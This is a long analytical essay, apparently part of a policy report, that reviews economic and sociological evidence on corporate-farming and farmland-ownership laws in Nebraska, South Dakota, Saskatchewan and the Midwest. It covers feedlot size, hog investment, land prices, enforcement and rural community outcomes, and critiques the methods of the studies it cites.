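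Limiting acreage was a poor way to limit the number of cattle in feedlots, because a feedlot can hold many cattle on little land. The Blackshirt plan puts 200,000 head on nearly 700 acres of concrete, or more than 280 per acre. At that density, a feedlot in the top size class, with 32,000 cattle, would need only a little over 110 acres. Older feedlots with dirt pens need more room, but a company that already owned several hundred acres in 1982 could still have grown substantially.

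But the exemption can't be the full explanation. It protected only companies that were already in Nebraska, so its effect should have faded as they closed or ran out of room to expand. If corporations were important to the growth of large feedlots elsewhere, Nebraska should have started to fall behind as new feedlots opened in Colorado, Kansas and Texas. The available data may not cover enough years to show this, especially since the figures for the other states end in 1995.

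Opponents had warned that the law would deprive large feedlots of capital, but families could make up at least part of the shortfall by selling outsiders up to 49 percent of their company's stock. This is one reason Nebraska might not have fallen behind at all. Azzam's summary doesn't include the number of families that sold stock, so it is unclear how much this mattered.

Some families didn't need outsiders to become very large. In a Nebraska Legislature debate (1999), Senator Bromm said he understood that one of the big packers was a family-owned company. He thought it could own cattle, feed them and take them "right on through slaughter" without violating Initiative 300. If he was right, the amendment allowed even one of the largest firms in the industry to integrate vertically.

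Hog farming is another example. In the early 1980s, Jim Pillen, now Nebraska's governor, and his father raised 60 sows on one farm and sold about 1,200 hogs a year, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Pillen's Rise*. Pillen Family Farms later became one of the state's biggest hog producers.

### Fewer corporate acres

Corporate-farming laws do seem to have affected who owned the land, even though the feedlot result might suggest they did nothing. Welsh, Carpentier and Hubbell (2001), in *On the Effectiveness of state anti-corporate farming laws in the United States*, combined a survey of agricultural lawyers with state data from the Census of Agriculture. They found that some of the nine states' laws were much stricter than others, that their relative strictness had changed over time, and that strengthening a law tended to limit the acreage owned by nonfamily corporations.

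Legislatures revised these laws several times, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. South Dakota tightened its law in 1988, for example, and Oklahoma gave corporations more flexibility in 1991. These changes let researchers compare a state with its own past, which is more informative than comparing two states, such as Nebraska and Texas, on a single date.

The study leaves some doubt about cause and effect. Only nine states had such laws, so a few of them could strongly influence the result. The strictness of a law also depends partly on the lawyers' judgment. Politics could have produced the pattern too. Where corporations own little land, there are fewer corporate owners to resist a stricter law, and where they own a lot, the state may come under pressure to loosen its law. The finding is best read as moderate evidence that strict laws reduced corporate ownership.

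Land can also leave corporate ownership without much changing on the farm. If an insurance company sells a 5,000-acre farm to the family that rents it, the state has 5,000 fewer corporate acres but the same number of large farms. If the land instead moves into a trust or partnership that the law allows, even the people who profit from it may stay the same. The census would record less corporate farmland in either case.

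This is why the acreage study and the feedlot study can both be right. Lyson and Welsh write that the laws "do not proscribe large-scale farming" and that they aim to keep decisions in the hands of people on the farm. A qualifying family's feedlot satisfies the laws whether it holds 50 head or 50,000.

The two studies also measured different things. Welsh and colleagues looked at farmland, most of which is cropland and pasture, while Schroeter and colleagues counted feedlots, which take up little land. A law could keep corporations from buying wheat fields without affecting the size of feedlots. A corporation could also own many thousands of cattle and barely show up in the acreage figures.

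Supporters' claims are mostly about ownership too. The Center for Rural Affairs, which campaigned for Initiative 300, credits it with helping Nebraska keep more independent cattle feeders and fewer corporate-owned hogs than neighboring states. That could be true even if the independent feeders' businesses grew as fast as everyone else's. Voters who wanted local families to control farming may have valued that control whatever the size of their farms, but the feedlot evidence is disappointing for voters who wanted many small farms. A rule about who may own AI data centers would probably have the same weakness unless it also limited how much computing power one owner could hold.

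Even if a law had removed all 1,075 large nonfamily corporate farms, families would still have had the machinery and indoor feeding that were letting them expand.

### After the courts ended the laws

Researchers can also measure a law's effects after a court strikes it down. Judges and litigants determine the timing, so it is less likely than the timing of a legislature's decision to reflect what farmers in the state wanted at that moment. A federal district judge ruled against Nebraska's Initiative 300 on December 15, 2005, according to Cornhusker Economics (2007), and a federal appeals court did the same on December 13, 2006. If the law had been holding back large feedlots, their number should have grown faster in Nebraska than in other states after those rulings.

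Nobody appears to have repeated Schroeter and colleagues' feedlot analysis in a published study using data from after 2006. The research index IDEAS lists seven later works that cite their paper, on subjects such as Russian and Ukrainian farm conglomerates, California's pork rules and a Nebraska program to promote livestock, but none appears to repeat the analysis.

Between 1996 and 2019, Nebraska was the only major cattle-feeding state where the number of cattle entering feedlots increased, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Nebraska Feedlots Place Heavier Cattle to Narrow the Cattle Feeding Gap*. Monthly placements fell from 240,000 in 2000 to 180,000 in 2019 in Colorado, and from 500,000 in 2005 to 450,000 in 2019 in Kansas. On February 1, 2026, Nebraska had 2.68 million cattle on feed, Kansas had 2.35 million, and Colorado had 920,000 (USDA 2026).

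Nebraska's growth doesn't fit the prediction that Initiative 300 would drive the beef business away. But the growth began while the law was in force and continued after it ended, so it doesn't show that either the law or its removal helped. The state has other advantages. Kee Jim, a founder of Blackshirt, said the company chose Dundy County partly for its abundant corn and the region's 11 major slaughterhouses. Statewide totals also don't show whether the extra cattle went to large or small feedlots.

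South Dakota's strict rule ended earlier, in August 2003, when a federal appeals court struck down Amendment E. Since then the state has gained large hog and dairy farms and lost smaller ones, according to a state economic study cited in the High Plains Reader. Kathy Tyler of the activist group Dakota Rural Action blamed the end of the law and told the paper that the state had no small hog farmers left.

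The timing fits Tyler's account, but hog and dairy farming were consolidating across the country in the same years. To show that the ruling made a difference, a study would have to find that South Dakota changed faster than similar states. Any such comparison would measure the effect of loosening the law rather than removing it, because the state's less strict 1974 corporate-farming statute stayed in force.

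*The Impacts of Foreign Ownership Restrictions on Agricultural Land Prices and Productivity* (Orlando, 2026) uses the same kind of comparison to study limits on foreign buyers that several Midwestern states passed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It applies a staggered difference-in-differences method, which allows for states acting in different years, to about 50 years of state data. Most of the estimated effects on agricultural productivity were not statistically significant.

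If limits on buyers had kept farms from reaching an efficient size, productivity should eventually have been lower. Orlando's result is therefore broadly consistent with the feedlot study, but Orlando did not measure farm size, so the evidence about it is only indirect. The foreign-ownership laws may also have excluded too few buyers to affect farm size.

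## What did the limits do to investment and land prices?

A law that keeps some people from buying farms also keeps their money out of farming. Opponents of Initiative 300 predicted that Nebraska's farms would run short of capital, and critics of a similar law in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan blamed it for low land prices. Economists have tested both claims, but the evidence on investment is thin and comes mostly from one study of hog farming in Nebraska. They have studied land prices more, especially in Saskatchewan, which shut out most buyers from the rest of Canada in 1974 and readmitted them in 2003.

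### Hog herds in Nebraska

Indoor hog barns are expensive, and before Initiative 300 passed in 1982, much of the money for them came from outside farming. Nebraska Studies' *Hog Factories* describes how insurance companies, out-of-state investors and even cattle feeders invested in Nebraska hog barns, attracted by good prices and tax breaks. *Testing the Impact of Corporate Farming Laws on Hog Industry Growth* (Matthey and Royer, 1999) examined whether the state's herds responded more slowly to the market once nonfamily corporations could no longer invest.

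They used a partial adjustment model, which the economist Marc Nerlove introduced in 1956. It assumes that farmers have a herd size in mind, given the price of hogs and the cost of feed, but can't reach it immediately because barns and breeding take time and money. In each period they close only a fraction of the gap:

herd now − herd last period = λ × (desired herd − herd last period)

The fraction λ (lambda) is the speed of adjustment. If λ is 1, farmers reach the desired herd in one period, and if it is 0, the herd never changes. Nobody can observe the desired herd, so Matthey and Royer estimated it from hog prices and feed costs a year earlier. They used counts of the hogs on Nebraska farms every June and December from 1963 to 1996, so each period is half a year. They let λ change in 1974, after grain exports to the Soviet Union had raised the demand for feed, and again at the end of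 1983, because they expected Initiative 300, passed in late 1982, to take about a year to affect the herd.

Each half-year before mid-1974, farmers closed 79.7% of the gap between the number of hogs they had and the number they wanted. From then until the end of 1983 they closed 22.7% per half-year, and afterward only 4.6%. The half-life is the time it takes to close half of the gap. If farmers close a share λ each half-year, it equals ln(0.5) / ln(1 − λ) half-years, which is about 1.3 years at the 1974–1983 speed and about 7.3 years at the later speed. If farmers wanted 100,000 more hogs, they would add about 64,000 within two years at the 1974–1983 speed and about 17,000 at the later speed.

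Matthey and Royer also estimated separate speeds for breeding stock and for market hogs:

| Herd | λ before the end of 1983 | λ after | Half-life before | Half-life after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hogs | 0.227 | 0.046 | 1.3 years | 7.3 years |
| Breeding stock | 0.164 | 0.067 | 1.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Market hogs | 0.444 | 0.144 | 0.6 years | 2.2 years |

Adjustment slowed in all three herds, but the sizes of the changes are doubtful. After 1983 the whole herd appears to adjust more slowly than either of its parts, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how the model is set up. The estimates are also imprecise. λ for all hogs fell by 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.16, so the drop could have been as small as about 0.02. A drop that small would have lengthened the half-life only from 1.3 years to about 1.5.

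The pattern doesn't fit the capital explanation especially well either. Breeding takes more capital than fattening, so a shortage of capital should have slowed breeding herds the most, but λ fell more for market hogs (68 percent) than for breeding stock (59 percent).

To check the timing, Matthey and Royer reran the model with the change at various dates between mid-1981 and 1986. The end of 1983 fit best. Something probably changed around then, but Initiative 300 was only one of several possible causes. Land values were also falling and credit was scarce because of the farm crisis, and the study doesn't compare the slowdown in hog farms with that in a state without such a law.

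Matthey and Royer also acknowledge that the state's hog farmers had mostly finished a round of building by 1983. In the late 1970s, most of the major producers bought indoor housing for their sows, which was expected to last about 15 years. Farmers with new barns had little reason to build more, whatever the law allowed. Investment picked up again from 1994, about when the old barns were due for replacement, even though Initiative 300 was still in force.

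The model also assumes that herds grow and shrink at the same speed, whereas a ban on outside investors should mainly slow growth. Matthey and Royer planned to estimate the two speeds separately and to add other states. In a 2001 revision, they again concluded that the restrictions had made Nebraska's herds slower to adjust. The law may well have slowed investment in hogs, but the study is weak evidence for it, and the better-controlled study of feedlots found no effect on feedlot size. The argument about capital still came up again when Nebraska's legislature voted to let packers own hogs, and the bill's sponsor said packers' contracts would reassure lenders, according to Pork Business' *Lawmakers Pass Bill to End Ban on Meatpacker-owned Hogs*.

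### How excluding buyers affects land prices

Farmers can build more barns but can make almost no new farmland, so excluding some buyers should affect the price of land rather than the amount. *Effects of Ownership Restrictions on Farmland Values in Saskatchewan* (Carlberg, 2002) explains this with auction theory, since farmland in the province is usually sold at auction.

Suppose three people bid for a parcel at an open auction. A buyer from another province would pay up to $300 an acre, and two local farmers would pay up to $280 and $250. The outsider wins at about $280, when the higher-bidding farmer drops out. If the law bars the outsider, that farmer wins at about $250, and the seller gets $30 an acre less. But if the outsider would have paid no more than $200, the law makes no difference. The effect on prices depends on how many outsiders want land and how much they would pay, so economists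 have to measure it.

### Saskatchewan's ban and its repeal

Saskatchewan's law dates from 1974. A special committee of the legislature wanted to make it easier for farm families to pass land to the next generation, and was also concerned about growing farms and a shrinking rural population. The committee recommended limiting ownership to Canadian citizens, but the legislature went further and favored Saskatchewan residents (Lawley 2017, *Ownership Restrictions and Farmland Values*). Residents could buy as much land as they liked, even if they didn't farm, while everyone else could own only a small amount. That amount changed several times, and in the 1990s it was 320 acres for other Canadians and 10 acres for foreigners.

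On January 1, 2003, the province removed the limit for all Canadian residents and for companies wholly owned by Canadians. Foreigners could still own only 10 acres. Neighboring Manitoba already had similar rules, so Lawley could compare the two provinces before and after the change.

Lawley used records of individual sales from 1995 to 2010 in southeastern Saskatchewan and southwestern Manitoba. To compare like with like, Lawley left out land with buildings, sales between relatives and parcels with no close match in the other province, then adjusted for soil, farm income, population and oil jobs. The yearly changes in price, after inflation, were:

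| | 1995–2002 | 2003–2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | −1.2% | 3.1% | 4.3 points |
| Manitoba | 1.7% | 3.3% | 1.6 points |
| Difference | −2.9 points | −0.2 points | 2.7 points |

Price growth sped up in both provinces, but much more in Saskatchewan. Lawley's main estimate, 2.6 points a year, differs slightly from the table because of rounding. Other versions of the analysis gave 1.9 to 3.1 points. Over eight years, that adds up to an increase of 15 to 25 percent, or $38 to $62 an acre in 2002 Canadian dollars.

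Difference-in-differences studies usually compare two places that were moving in parallel and look for a gap that opens after a law changes. In Lawley's study, Saskatchewan was falling behind Manitoba before 2003 and kept pace with it afterward, so the estimate depends on assuming that Saskatchewan would have kept falling behind at the same rate if the law had stayed. That assumption may be wrong, because Manitoba's hog and potato industries grew quickly in the 1990s, which could have widened the gap temporarily. When Lawley allowed for both industries, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, the lowest in the range.

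Several checks support the finding. Lawley tried false dates before 2003 for the change, and none showed a break in the trend. Leaving out the area around a new oil field hardly changed the estimate. The timing also fits, because outside investors took a few years to arrive. They made about 1 percent of purchases in 2005 and about 4 percent a year from 2007 to 2010, and Saskatchewan's prices began to keep up with Manitoba's in 2006.

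Four percent of purchases could be enough to move prices across a province, because little farmland comes up for sale in any year and outsiders can raise the price of land they don't buy by bidding against the farmer who does. Investors may also have moved money from Manitoba to Saskatchewan, which would have lowered Manitoba's prices and made the effect look larger than it was. Lawley expected this bias to be small, but couldn't measure it.

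### Why other studies of the same law disagree

Carlberg had found no statistically significant effect on land prices, using Alberta for comparison instead of Manitoba. The model used yearly averages for each province from 1950 to 1999 to predict land values from earlier land values, farm receipts and whether the law was in force. The law's coefficient for Saskatchewan was 0.036, with a standard error of 0.054, which is a small increase in land values, whereas critics of the law had claimed a decrease.

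Carlberg concluded that the law's effect was worth less than half a million dollars across the whole province, but that figure is many times too small because the calculation divides the coefficient by the average logarithm of land value. The model uses logarithms, so the coefficient of 0.036 means an increase of about 3.7 percent. The margin of error runs from a cut of about 7 percent in a year's land values to a rise of about 15 percent. Lawley's estimate of 2.6 points a year is well within that range, so the two results don't really contradict each other. Carlberg's data couldn't have detected an effect of that size. Carlberg wrote that 50 yearly averages were too few for strong conclusions. A later study by Carlberg, Ferguson and Furtan found, according to Lawley, that the law had lowered prices by $6 to $48 an acre.

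*The Effect of Saskatchewan's Ownership Restrictions on Farmland Values* (Gabruch and Micheels, 2017) estimated a larger effect than Lawley did. It also used provincial averages, but its data ran to 2014, twelve years after the province reopened its land market. In its two models, keeping out other Canadians slowed price growth by 3.75 or 4.45 percentage points a year, but both estimates were significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. When a single variable for the years 1974 to 2002 replaced the separate ones for Canadian and foreign buyers, the estimate fell to about 2.6 points and was no longer significant.

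Gabruch and Micheels compared Saskatchewan only with itself at other times. The limit on foreigners stayed in place after 2002, so their estimate for Canadian buyers comes mostly from comparing 1974–2002 with later years, when prices were rising faster in Manitoba too. In Lawley's figures, Saskatchewan's price growth sped up by 4.3 points after 2003, almost exactly what Gabruch and Micheels attribute to the law. But Manitoba's sped up by 1.6 points with no change in its law, and subtracting that brings the two studies' estimates close together.

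Gabruch and Micheels also calculated that, without the limits on Canadians, land would have cost $1,147 an acre in 2014, about $104 more than it did. They got this figure by raising each year's growth rate by about 4.4 percent, so that growth of 5 percent became 5.2 percent. But their model implies 4.45 extra percentage points of growth every year. Over the 29 years from 1974 to 2002, that would have multiplied the 2014 price by about 3.5, to roughly $3,700 an acre. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since land in Alberta, a richer province with no limit on other Canadians, cost $2,092 an acre.

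Lawley's study is the most reliable of the three because it uses actual sales and a neighboring province as a comparison. It suggests that a very strict rule, which shut out nearly everyone who lived outside a province of about a million people, had a moderate effect.

### Limits on foreign buyers in the Midwest

US limits on foreign buyers excluded far fewer people than Saskatchewan's law did, yet Orlando estimates a larger effect. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Minnesota, Missouri and Iowa barred foreigners from buying farmland, while North Dakota, South Dakota, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin limited how many acres foreigners could own. Orlando's staggered method compares each of these states only with states that never passed such a law. An ordinary difference-in-differences regression might also compare Iowa after its 1980 law with Missouri, where a 1978 law was already affecting prices.

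Orlando found that state bans lowered land prices by $1,008 an acre and acreage limits lowered them by $537, in 2015 dollars. Both reductions were statistically significant. A simpler regression gave reductions of $624 and $517, and the second was not significant.

The price estimates are hard to believe at face value. A reduction of $1,008 is 38 percent of the average land price in the data. That is a bigger effect than Lawley found for a law that kept out other Canadians as well as foreigners. Gabruch and Micheels found no significant effect from excluding foreigners, and suggested that few foreigners had been buying land in Saskatchewan.

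Part of the reduction probably had other causes. Orlando notes that the seven states are in the Midwest and Northeast, whereas the comparison states are spread across the country. If the farm crisis of the 1980s hit Midwestern land harder than land elsewhere, the estimated effect of the new laws would include some of the fall caused by the crisis. Five of the seven states also adopted corporate-farming laws in the 1970s, which excluded American buyers too. The prices are farmers' own estimates of their land's value, averaged over whole states. The study is reasonable evidence that restrictions on buyers lowered prices, but it can't show how much of the drop came from excluding foreigners.

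Orlando warns that cheaper land could discourage investment, because buyers may take the lower price as a sign of lower future earnings. The estimates for productivity, meaning farm output relative to inputs such as land and labor, don't show this harm. All were slightly positive, and most were not statistically significant. Orlando's explanation is that owners often don't farm the land themselves, so a law about owners may have little effect on how it is farmed.

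### Who gains and who loses

When a new law lowers the price of land, the people who already own land lose, and so do the buyers the law excludes. Farmers close to retirement lose the most, since many plan to live on the money from selling their land. Owners who keep farming don't have to sell at the lower price, but they can't borrow as much against their land.

People who buy land after the law passes pay less, which is what supporters want for young farmers. But they will also get less when they sell, unless the law has changed by then. The lasting benefit is a smaller loan. At Lawley's middle estimate of $52 an acre, the buyer of a 160-acre parcel would save $8,320 on the price. At 5 percent interest, that is about $400 a year, which would help but probably wouldn't decide whether someone could start farming.

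Loosening the law raises land prices. Lawley calculated that the 2003 change was worth between $63,000 and $103,000 to the owner of an average Saskatchewan farm of 1,668 acres. That overstates the gain for most farmers, because they rent some of their land. Gabruch and Micheels estimate that the average farm owns 1,072 acres, which would reduce the gain to between $41,000 and $66,000. The rest went to landlords. Anyone who bought under the old law and sold after it changed did especially well.

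Neither Saskatchewan's law nor the Midwestern ones reserved the cheaper land for small farms. *Who owns Saskatchewan's Farmland?* (Magnan, Qualman and colleagues, 2026) counted, from the province's land titles, 36 private owners of more than 10,000 acres in 2018 and 84 in 2023, excluding those who were mainly investors. Their combined land grew from about 600,000 acres to 1.44 million, which was 2.4 percent of the province's farmland. Investors' share had settled below 1.5 percent. If big local farms are among the busiest buyers, keeping outsiders away makes it cheaper for those farms to expand. A law meant to protect family farms could then speed up consolidation, although the price studies did not measure this.

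Tenants may not gain much either. The rent a farmer can afford depends mostly on what the land earns, and a ban on outside buyers doesn't change that. The ban could also leave less land to rent, since investors usually lease out what they buy.

Landowners bear most of the cost of these laws because the supply of land is fixed, so a lower price doesn't reduce the amount available to farm. AI data centers are more like hog barns, because companies have to keep building them. A law that barred some investors from owning data centers would probably slow construction as well as lower the value of existing ones. Slower construction could be a drawback if the legislature only wanted more owners, or the purpose of the law if it wanted less computing power.

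### Enforcing the rule in Saskatchewan

A law that lowers prices by keeping out the highest bidders also gives those bidders a reason to get around it. Saskatchewan's Farm Land Security Board is responsible for catching those who do. It can require buyers to declare who owns them, and it can order land sold if the purchase was illegal. But the province has about 40,000 farmland sales a year and no central record of leases, according to the Provincial Auditor of Saskatchewan's *Regulating Foreign Ownership of Saskatchewan Farmland* (2024). The audit found that the board had ordered five such sales since 2020 and might have missed other foreign purchases.

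In the fall of 2025, the audit led the opposition to accuse the government of letting foreigners buy land illegally and to demand a public inquiry. Premier Scott Moe replied that the province had tightened its rules, according to *Foreign ownership of farmland a hot topic at Sask. Legislature*. Amendments that October had clarified when the board could fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. According to the law firm Miller Thomson, the board can fine an owner who has moved abroad and not sold the excess land within five years.

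A $10,000 fine is small compared with the value of the land. A 160-acre parcel was worth about $167,000 at the 2014 average of about $1,043 an acre, and Magnan and colleagues report that prices rose an average of 11 percent a year between 2005 and 2024. An order to sell is a stronger deterrent, but the owner may still profit if the price has risen in the meantime.

It is unclear how much illegal buying there is. Magnan and colleagues found no evidence of foreign ownership, but they looked only at investors with at least 3,000 acres and other owners with at least 10,000, so they would have missed a foreigner who owned a few parcels. A provincial advisory committee heard complaints about foreign owners several times, but its chair, Ken McDonald, said nobody had given it names or evidence, according to The Western Producer's *Saskatchewan to examine farmland ownership law*. He still wanted heavier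 penalties, to reflect the higher value of land.

The province has also tightened the rules for Canadian buyers. In 2014 the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests the national pension fund, bought more than 115,000 acres of Saskatchewan farmland. The next year the province barred pension plans and some investment trusts from buying more, but exempted the land this board already owned. The board decided to sell in 2017 for its own reasons, and had sold all its land there by 2023. The province removed the exemption in October 2025, as The Western Producer's *Saskatchewan amends farm land ownership regulations* reported.

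Magnan and colleagues suggest that the province consider a size cap on farmland like Prince Edward Island's. The government announced a full review of its law in April 2026 (Baldwin, *Farmland Security Act Survey Open*, 2026) and opened a public survey in October. The province said it would use the answers to make sure any changes met people's needs (650 CKOM, *Public consultations open on Farm Security Act*, 2026).

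## Were rural communities better off under the laws?

Supporters of corporate-farming laws often worried about towns as much as farms. They argued that family farms keep money and people nearby, whereas a corporation sends its profits elsewhere. Since the laws seem to have done little to change the size of farms, any benefit to towns probably came from a change in who owned the farms. Since the 1930s, social scientists have studied how large farms affect nearby communities, and they have found harm more often than not. But the evidence that the laws themselves helped comes mainly from one study, which can't separate the laws' effect from that of other differences between states.

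### Arvin and Dinuba

In the early 1940s Walter Goldschmidt, an anthropologist working for the USDA, compared two towns in California's San Joaquin Valley. Officials were deciding whether to enforce a limit on farm acreage, and Goldschmidt wanted to know how their decision would affect rural communities. The towns had similar populations and customs, but large farms with absentee owners were more common around Arvin, while more of the farms around Dinuba belonged to the families who ran them.

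Dinuba had 62 businesses and Arvin had 35, according to *The Future of Nebraska's Family Farms* (2006), a CounterPunch opinion piece. Dinuba also had a high school, three public parks and twice as many civic associations as Arvin, which had no high school and one playground, on land leased from a corporation. Lobao and Stofferahn's *The community effects of industrialized farming* reports that Arvin's families were poorer and that more of its people worked for wages.

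Goldschmidt attributed the differences "confidently and overwhelmingly" to the scale of farming. The idea that large, absentee-run farms harm nearby towns became known as the Goldschmidt hypothesis. Where a few people own the farms, most of the others work for them, so the town has a small middle class and few people independent enough to take part in public life.

The USDA at first suppressed the report, and opponents burned it in public. Hayes and Olmstead (1984) made the more serious challenge in *Farm Size and Community Quality*, arguing that the towns were not a close match because they had developed in different economic, demographic and geographic settings. They accepted that the hypothesis might be right but thought the two towns offered little support for it.

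Goldschmidt had considered some other explanations. *As You Sow* includes tables comparing the towns' soil and irrigation costs. A California project revisited the towns in 1977 and found that Dinuba was still better off. But whatever caused Arvin's poverty in the 1940s could still have been affecting the town in 1977, so the second visit couldn't identify the cause.

### The study of 433 counties

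Lyson and Welsh studied many more places and looked at the laws directly. They selected the 433 counties where, in both 1982 and 1992, farms covered at least 75 percent of the land and farm sales made up at least half of all business receipts. Of these, 292 were in the nine states with corporate-farming laws.

They compared the share of families in poverty, the unemployment rate and the share of farms reporting cash gains. They also built an index of large-scale, absentee farming that combined the share of sales from farms selling at least $500,000 a year, the share of operators who did not live on their farms and the share of farms run by tenants. For 1992 they added the share of hired labor on the largest farms.

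Lyson and Welsh analyzed each outcome in two ways. A cross-section compared the counties around 1990. A lagged panel used each county's characteristics around 1980, including the earlier level of the outcome, to predict the outcome around 1990. This kept poverty that already existed in 1980 from being attributed to a state's law. Data on cash gains began only in 1987, so the panel for that outcome covers five years.

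In all six analyses, counties in states with laws did better, and each result was significant at the 0.1 percent level. The coefficients are standardized, which means they are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the counties differ. They need converting, because a county either has a law or doesn't. With 67.4 percent of counties under a law, the yes-or-no variable has a standard deviation of √(0.674 × 0.326), or 0.469. Going from no law to a law is therefore a step of 1/0.469, or 2.13 standard deviations, and multiplying each coefficient by 2.13 gives the gap between counties with and without a law:

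| Outcome | Coefficient, 1990 cross-section | Coefficient, 1980–90 panel | Gap in standard deviations, cross-section | Gap in standard deviations, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family poverty | −0.180 | −0.103 | 0.38 lower | 0.22 lower |
| Unemployment | −0.198 | −0.095 | 0.42 lower | 0.20 lower |
| Farms with cash gains | 0.270 | 0.244 | 0.58 higher | 0.52 higher |

If the standard deviation of county poverty rates were six percentage points, for example, poverty would be 2.3 points lower under a law in the cross-sectional estimate and 1.3 points lower in the panel estimate.

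Those would be large effects for such laws. Nonfamily corporations accounted for only a small share of farm sales, and several states let existing ones continue, so keeping out the rest would have changed a small part of most counties' economies.

### Did the laws cause the difference?

To try to rule out other explanations, Lyson and Welsh controlled for average income, education, the Native American and Black shares of the population, and two farm regions, besides the farming index. They also controlled for the share of each state's workers in unions, which they hoped would capture some of the other differences between states. The panel was a further safeguard. Its coefficients for poverty and unemployment are about half as large, which suggests that much of the gap already existed in 1980.

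Eight of the nine states had also passed their laws by 1980, and Nebraska followed in 1982. The panel therefore compares how two groups of states fared during the 1980s, not how counties fared before and after a law. The farm crisis hit some places much harder than others during that decade.

Lyson and Welsh also controlled for only two of the USDA's nine farm regions, the Heartland and the Prairie Gateway. The Heartland is mostly the Corn Belt, and they describe the Prairie Gateway as mainly Texas, Oklahoma and Nebraska. The Prairie Gateway control is useful because Texas had no law against farm consolidation and the other two states did. But most of the Dakotas' counties fall outside both regions, so the analysis groups them with farm counties in the rest of the country.

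The laws also vary only by state. Counties in one state share a tax system, schools policy, weather and crop prices, so 292 counties in nine states provide much less information than 292 unrelated counties would. Suppose that state-wide causes account for a tenth of the variation in poverty that the controls leave unexplained. With about 32 counties per state, the standard correction is

292 / (1 + 31 × 0.1) ≈ 71

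The 292 counties would then provide about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the margins of error would roughly double. A result that was barely significant at the 0.1 percent level would no longer be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Lyson and Welsh do not describe correcting for this.

States may also have passed these laws because their rural communities were already strong. In 2001 Lyson, Torres and Welsh found that farm counties with more voting, church attendance and self-employment had better conditions, and that these factors often weakened the link between large farms and hardship. The 2005 study doesn't control for any of them. Lyson and Welsh suggest that engaged citizens may use the laws to protect their communities, but the same citizens could have made their counties better off without the laws.

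A comparison among the nine states avoids some of these problems. *Amendment E, Rural Communities and the Family Farm* (Redlin and Redlin, 2004) describes a 2001 version of the study in which counties under stricter laws had lower unemployment and more farms with cash gains than counties under looser ones. The paper mentions no difference in poverty. These results are mildly encouraging for supporters of the laws, but the comparison covers only nine states.

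The study's funding is another reason for caution. Lyson and Welsh acknowledge a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund to Friends of the Constitution, which Radio Iowa's *Study shows controls on corporate farms lead to prosperity* (2002) describes as a coalition of Nebraska farm groups. In a Nebraska Legislature (1986) floor debate, Senator Conway, who was proposing to narrow Initiative 300, said he had a letter from Friends of the Constitution and that the group supported the initiative. Lyson and Welsh state that their conclusions are their own. Funding from a supporter doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent team to repeat the analysis.

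### Did the laws make large farms less harmful?

Lyson and Welsh also concluded that the laws reduce the harm large farms do. In their cross-section, the coefficient linking the large-farm index to poverty fell from 0.253 to 0.096 when they added the law to the model. But it would also have fallen if large farms were simply less common in states with laws. A test of their conclusion needs an interaction term, which lets the effect of large farms differ between the two groups of states:

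poverty = a + b × scale + c × law + d × (scale × law) + controls

In this equation, b is the effect of large-scale farming without a law, and b + d is its effect with one. If the laws reduce the harm, d is negative. The published models estimate b and c but leave out d, so they implicitly assume that large farms do the same harm with or without a law.

The unemployment panel seems to offer stronger support, but a minus sign in it may be a mistake. When the law is added to the regression, the coefficient on large-scale farming goes from 0.433 to −0.310, which would imply that large farms reduce unemployment. Lyson and Welsh read the change of sign as a hint of an interaction. But adding a second variable to a regression changes the first one's coefficient by roughly the second one's coefficient times a factor that reflects how closely the two are related. In the poverty results that factor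 is 0.8 to 0.9. In the unemployment panel the law's coefficient is only −0.095, so the factor would have to be nearly 8, which is hard to believe. If the coefficient on large-scale farming were +0.310 instead of −0.310, the factor would be about 1.3.

### Fifty-one studies of large farms

Lobao and Stofferahn reviewed 51 studies of industrialized farming, a term they use for farms that are either very large or organized like other businesses, with separate owners, managers and workers. They classed 29 studies as finding mostly harm, 13 as mixed and 9 as finding no harm. The results varied with the method:

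| Method | Mostly harm | Mixed | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case studies of communities | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Statistics on counties, towns or states | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Regional economic models | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Surveys | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 27 studies that used statistics on whole counties, towns or states, only 12 found mostly harm, compared with 17 of the other 24. Eight of the nine studies that found no harm were in this statistical group. Statistical studies cover more places and can control for more differences, so it matters that they found harm less often. But they tend to measure income and jobs. Case studies and surveys can pick up conflict between neighbors or a decline in civic life, which government data rarely record.

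The count gives every study equal weight, though one surveyed 36 Missouri grape growers and some of the statistical studies covered most of the country's counties. Arvin and Dinuba count twice, once for Goldschmidt's study and once for the 1977 follow-up. Eleven of the 51 studies also found some benefit, usually higher total income in the community.

The review grew out of work Lobao and Stofferahn did for states defending their laws in court. Lobao prepared evidence for South Dakota in 2000, and North Dakota's attorney general hired Stofferahn in 2006 to update it, as Stofferahn later told North Dakota legislators. Because judges give peer-reviewed work the most weight, Lobao and Stofferahn favored it and left out most theses and extension-service reports. Journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so this choice could have made harm look more common than it is.

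Even if the review is right about large farms, it isn't evidence for corporate-farming laws. The problems blamed on big hog operations, such as smell, breathing problems and lower house prices nearby, depend on the number of animals and how the farm handles manure, so a family that qualifies for an exemption can cause all of them. Of the 51 studies, Lobao and Stofferahn single out only Lyson and Welsh's as addressing the laws' role, and they call for more research on whether the laws or the states' wider regulation protected the counties.

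### Later evidence

More recent research suggests that the link between farms and towns varies by region. In *Town and Country*, Deller and Boyce (2025) conclude that support for Goldschmidt comes mostly from regions that rely heavily on farming, such as the Great Plains, and that studies of rural America as a whole often find little connection. They also argue that farms now depend on towns more than towns depend on farms. Between 1996 and 2023, the average farm household got 84 percent of its income from work and other sources off the farm.

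Absentee farming is more consistently linked with hardship than farm size is. *Agriculture and community wellbeing* (Schlake, 2023) summarizes a 2021 study in which Park and Deller found that places with more farms selling over $500,000 a year had higher earnings per job and better health, but also more poverty and fewer homeowners. Places where more farmers lived away from their farms had lower earnings, less homeownership, fewer business startups and more poverty. These are correlations, but they support laws that require an owner to live or work on the farm more than they support laws that only ban corporations.

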